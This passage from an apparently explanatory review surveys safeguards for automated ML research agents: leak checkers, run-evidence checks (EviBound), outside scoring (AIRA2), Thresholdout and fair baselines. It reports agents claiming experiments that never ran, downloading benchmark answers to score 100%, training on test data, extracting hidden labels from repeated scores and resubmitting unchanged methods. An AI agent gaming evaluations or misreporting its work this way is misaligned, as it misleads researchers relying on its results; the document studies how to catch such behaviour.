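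3. If it does, have the model write a corrected version and put it in place of the original.

In one example, the program had combined the training and test data on passengers of a fictional spaceship and filled in missing ages with the median of the combined data. The corrected version calculated its statistics from the training data alone and then applied them to the test data.

When Nam and colleagues left the checker out in this competition, accuracy on the validation data rose from 81.9% to 86.8% as the agent refined its program, while accuracy on the test data fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. The model had built features from the column it was supposed to predict, which is not available for test passengers.

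The leaky program therefore scored lower on held-out data than the version it replaced. This comparison shows how much the leak lowered the score, but not how much of that loss a repair would recover, because it doesn't include a score for the corrected program. One competition also can't show how often the checker misses a leak or rewrites correct code.

The checker adds at least one model call per program. To save time, it reads only the data preparation code, so it would miss an agent that chooses between versions by their test scores. Its false alarms are riskier than an auditor's because it changes the code without asking anyone.

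Having people confirm each alarm avoids unnecessary rewrites but takes time. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, used a deliberately sensitive search of files and logs for phrases that might indicate a leak. The search raised 348 alarms across seven tasks. People read them all and found no real leak. One of the phrases was "ground truth", which the agents used for test cases they had invented.

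Software can also block steps that would cause data leakage. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* proposes rules that reject such a step when the program calls it, so nobody has to find the leak afterwards. The rules cover only the kinds of leakage written into them, and they can't help if the test set was already in a language model's training data.

### Accepting a claim only with evidence from the run

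Some agents report results from experiments that never ran or never finished. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) presents a system that accepts a claim only if the records of the run support it. Before the run, the agent has to state what will count as proof, such as a run identifier, certain files and a plausible range for the score. The system rejects the plan if any of this is missing or a placeholder. After the run, a program searches the experiment log to confirm that the run exists, finished and produced the files.

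Chen compared three versions of the system on eight short tasks, such as training an image model on a small dataset. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Version | Verified | Not verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to reflect and self-criticise, no checks | 0 of 8 | 8, all claimed as successes |
| Check after the run only | 5 or 6 of 8 (Chen's tables disagree) | 2 failed the check |
| Checks before and after the run | 7 of 8 | 1 blocked before it ran |

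The result for the version without checks probably exaggerates the problem. Logging was optional in that version, so some of its experiments may have run properly without leaving the expected record. Chen also counts the two failures in the middle row as false claims, but the check stopped both before they reached the report. In those two cases, checking the plan in advance mainly prevented a wasted run.

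Chen ran each task once and argues that repetition is unnecessary because a record either exists or doesn't. But an agent may leave a record on one attempt and forget on the next, so eight single runs are weak evidence of how often agents leave records. With the full set of checks, the eight tasks took 26 minutes, only two minutes longer than without them.

These checks establish that an experiment took place, but not that its design was sound. In the example with 5,000 random features, the log would contain a finished run, a saved model and an error rate of 3%, so the claim would pass. The checks could also require the agent to supply a search for duplicate rows, a score on shuffled labels and the number of attempts the baseline received. The agent could then claim success only after doing that work, but Chen did not test such requirements.

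Outsiders often lack the records to make such checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that code was released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were released for only 38%.

### Scoring the work outside the agent

An agent that writes its own evaluation can make a mistake in it, or split the data in a way that happens to favour its method. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, moved evaluation out of the agent's reach. They split the labelled data once and kept the same split for every candidate program:

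- The agent trains its models on 80% of the cases.
- Another 10% guide the search. The agent receives a score on these cases but cannot see their labels.
- The last 10% decide which program to submit. The agent receives no information about them.

A separate program calculates all the scores. The competition's own test set then measures the submitted program.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 past competitions, three times each. They measured its percentile rank on the human leaderboard, from 0 (last) to 100 (first). For comparison, they let the agents split the data and report scores themselves.

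| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring outside the agent | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The gains are 15.0 and 19.7 points when calculated from the averages, but 13.0 and 18.4 in the paper's text. With either set of figures, extra time helped only when scoring was done outside the agent.

Earlier researchers had blamed this kind of stagnation on overfitting, in which a program is gradually fitted to its validation cases. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found little sign of it. Choosing the final program on the 10% that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%, so the untouched 10% contributed little here. They conclude that noise misled the agents, such as lucky splits and faulty evaluation code that gave perfect scores regardless of the data. The comparison can't separate the effects of the fixed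 split, the hidden labels and the outside scoring, because the agents lost all three together.

This safeguard leaves the agent with a fifth less labelled data for training, and someone has to prepare the split for each task.

This safeguard does not help when the agent can find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. They then read the code and found problems in 5 of the 11. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, including the answers, from the internet and built a table to look them up. It scored 100%, compared with a previous best of 78%. On another task, it trained on examples that were in fact the test set. The other three cases were less blatant. For example, the agent chose a language model that had probably seen the benchmark in training.

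Blocking internet access during the run would have prevented the downloads, but it also stops an agent from looking up better methods. New, unpublished test cases avoid this trade-off, though people have to collect them.

An outside scorer can also be wrong. Three safeguards in Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's system failed to catch the error in the agent-written program that scored sorting networks in reverse. The system ran the program on cases with known outcomes, had another agent try to trick it into accepting invalid solutions, and assigned the evaluation of the final result to an agent that had never seen the program.

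### Limiting what a hidden test reveals

Hiding the test labels is not enough if an agent can request its score as often as it likes. Suppose a two-class test has 1,000 cases and the server returns the exact accuracy. If the agent changes one prediction and resubmits, accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points if the new prediction is right and falls by the same amount if the old one was right, so each extra query reveals one label. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out some hidden labels from returned scores, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

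Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, analysed how much feedback is safe. Let β be the probability that the held-out data give a misleading score for a method chosen in advance. If the analyst has received k yes-or-no answers about those data, at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers were possible, and each could have led to a different method. Therefore

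probability of a misleading score ≤ 2ᵏ × β

If there are 10,000 held-out cases and a score counts as misleading when it is off by more than three percentage points, a standard bound puts β at no more than about 3 in 100 million. The probability of a misleading score is then at most about 0.003% after ten yes-or-no answers and 3% after 20. After 25, the formula no longer guarantees anything. A score with three decimal places can carry as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, so the guarantee can disappear after three such scores. This is a worst case, and most analysts would not use the information so efficiently.

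Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout that limits how much an analyst learns about the held-out data. The analyst submits a method, and the procedure compares its average result on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two averages are close, the procedure reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a value with random noise added. The number of queries it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

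The procedure requires a large held-out set, and the noise makes small improvements harder to detect. Dwork and colleagues illustrated it with a simple experiment on synthetic data, long before current agents existed.

*Compiled Agency* (2026) tests how reusing validation data affects agents that write game-playing programs. The researchers pause a session and continue it in two identical copies, one with the old validation cases and the other with new ones. They then score both finished programs on the same hidden test. The validation results match the theory's predictions for reused data. But AIRA2's results suggest that the effect can be small in practice, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) investigates why it stays small when agents query the same validation set repeatedly.

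### An agent that tries 100 variants

An example shows which errors a sealed test removes. An agent tries 100 variants of a method, chooses the one that scores best on 1,000 validation cases, and tests it once on another 1,000 cases that the agent has never had access to. Suppose every variant has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent.

A single variant's score has a standard deviation of about 1.26 points. The best of 100 variants is expected to score 2.51 standard deviations above the average, or about 83.2%, on the validation set. Its expected score on the sealed cases is 80%, because luck in the validation set doesn't carry over. The table adds one leak at a time to this experiment.

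| Leak | Winner's validation score | Expected sealed score | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.2% | 80% | 80% |
| The agent used the validation labels to build features, adding five points to every validation score | 87.8% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% of the cases in both sets are copies of training cases, which every variant has memorised | 85.0% | 82% | 80% |

The sealed test removes the error introduced by choosing the best of 100 variants, as well as a leak that affects only the validation set. It does not remove the copies, because they are in the sealed set too, which could easily happen if the dataset contained copies before anyone split it. Nor would it remove a feature such as blood-pressure medication, which would also be in the sealed set. Either way, the sealed score looks trustworthy because the agent never had access to the sealed cases.

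A sealed test also doesn't reveal an outdated baseline. Suppose the agent's method is 80% accurate, and the agent compares it with an old method that is 76% accurate, although a newer one reaches 81%. The test correctly measures a four-point gain over the old method, so the agent may report progress even though its method is worse than the newer one.

The sealed score is also imprecise. With 1,000 cases, the 95% margin is about 2.5 points in either direction, and reducing it to one point takes about 6,100 cases. Those cases can't be used for training or tuning. If the agent revises its method after a disappointing score, the sealed set has become another validation set, and the next measurement requires new cases.

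### Making the comparison fair

Giving systems equal computing resources can reverse the result of a comparison. AIRA2's percentile rank of 71.8 after 24 hours was slightly ahead of the 69.6 reported for FM-Agent 2.0, a rival that ran on the same language model. But AIRA2 used eight GPUs and FM-Agent 2.0 used one. On one GPU, AIRA2 reached only 56.8. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say they designed the system for large amounts of computing power. They also took the rivals' scores as published and held back training data that the rivals could use, so even the comparison on one GPU is not exact.

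A fair comparison of agents must also use the same language model. In Nam and colleagues' main result, MLE-STAR won a medal in 63.6% of attempts, compared with 25.8% for an older agent called AIDE, but MLE-STAR ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and AIDE on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. When both used Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of attempts, which reduced its 38-point lead to slightly less than half that size.

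Researchers can make experiments more reliable by giving every method the same budget. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) gives all agents in each comparison the same limit on cost or number of steps, and tests them on benchmarks other than the one used to select them.

The new method and the baseline also need equal tuning budgets. An agent with enough compute for 100 runs could give 50 to its own method and 50 to the baseline. If the variants differ by luck alone, halving the search lowers the new method's expected best score by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The loss may be larger if a longer search would have found a real improvement.

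When a baseline's original code is public, the agent should run it unchanged and check that it reproduces the published score before comparing anything with it. This rule would have stopped Trehan and Chopra's project that used a faulty copy of Dreamer. It will also stall many comparisons, since even the strongest agent in Salunkhe and colleagues' test reproduced fewer than half of the results for which everything was available.

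Preregistration requires an agent to commit to its baselines, datasets and measures of success in advance, so it can't drop a baseline that turns out to beat its own method. But if the agent chose an outdated baseline, preregistration won't correct that choice.

To find a better baseline, the agent has to consider methods beyond those its language model readily suggests. Nam and colleagues observed that models favour familiar methods. One model proposed logistic regression for a text-classification task, and for images AIDE mostly used a type of network from 2015. MLE-STAR searches the web for newer methods before it starts, and although it does this to improve its own entry, the same search could supply baselines. In Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's system, an auditing agent with internet access rejected a task because the record it was meant to beat was out of date. This is only one case, and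 looking up a published record is much easier than judging which of several methods suits a new problem.

### Combining safeguards in alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system that combines many of these safeguards. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

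Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Before training, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method without results, and the system froze the text to prevent later changes. Language models read the code to check that it matched the paper and used no benchmark data. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not see the test questions.

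The agents' instructions never mentioned one further benchmark, and the operating system blocked access to its data. For all ten behaviours, the method that scored best on the ordinary benchmarks also beat the untrained model on this hidden one.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which they acknowledge made it a validation set. For the final test they used Petri, a tool that probes a model's behaviour in simulated conversations, which they had not used to choose the methods. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

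This is good evidence that the improvements were real, but an untrained model is an easy baseline. In the other comparison, the agents' best methods beat the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers for each of the seven behaviours the researchers had worked on. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' score was the best from roughly 150 methods. If 150 methods were equally good, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner mention this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

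They also searched the logs of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping chance would raise its score. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its behaviour, and it was a lucky resubmission. Rerunning the leading methods with new random seeds would remove most of the advantage from luck. The search relied on Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody knows how much cheating it missed.

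Using several different benchmarks, a safeguard that was tested separately, seems to matter. When the agents tried to improve their score on only one benchmark, the resulting method did not work well beyond it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also removed the shared forum, the literature review and internet access one at a time, but they did not do this with the frozen papers, the code checks or the hidden benchmark, so the system's success can't be credited to any of those last three.

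### Gaps in the evidence

Some of the tests described here are already old. Nam and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Chen tested EviBound on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer model may introduce fewer leaks, but it may also be better at getting around a check. No published test seems to have compared the same current research agents with and without Thresholdout or equal tuning budgets. Researchers could test tuning budgets fairly simply by giving agents the same task with and without the equal-budget rule and counting how often the claimed improvement holds up against an expert-tuned baseline.

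All the tests of hidden data also used tasks that a program can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research can't be scored this way and are hard for people to supervise, so humans and agents can miss the same systematic errors and become falsely confident. Judging whether a baseline is strong enough for a new problem can be such a task, because there is often no answer key to hide.
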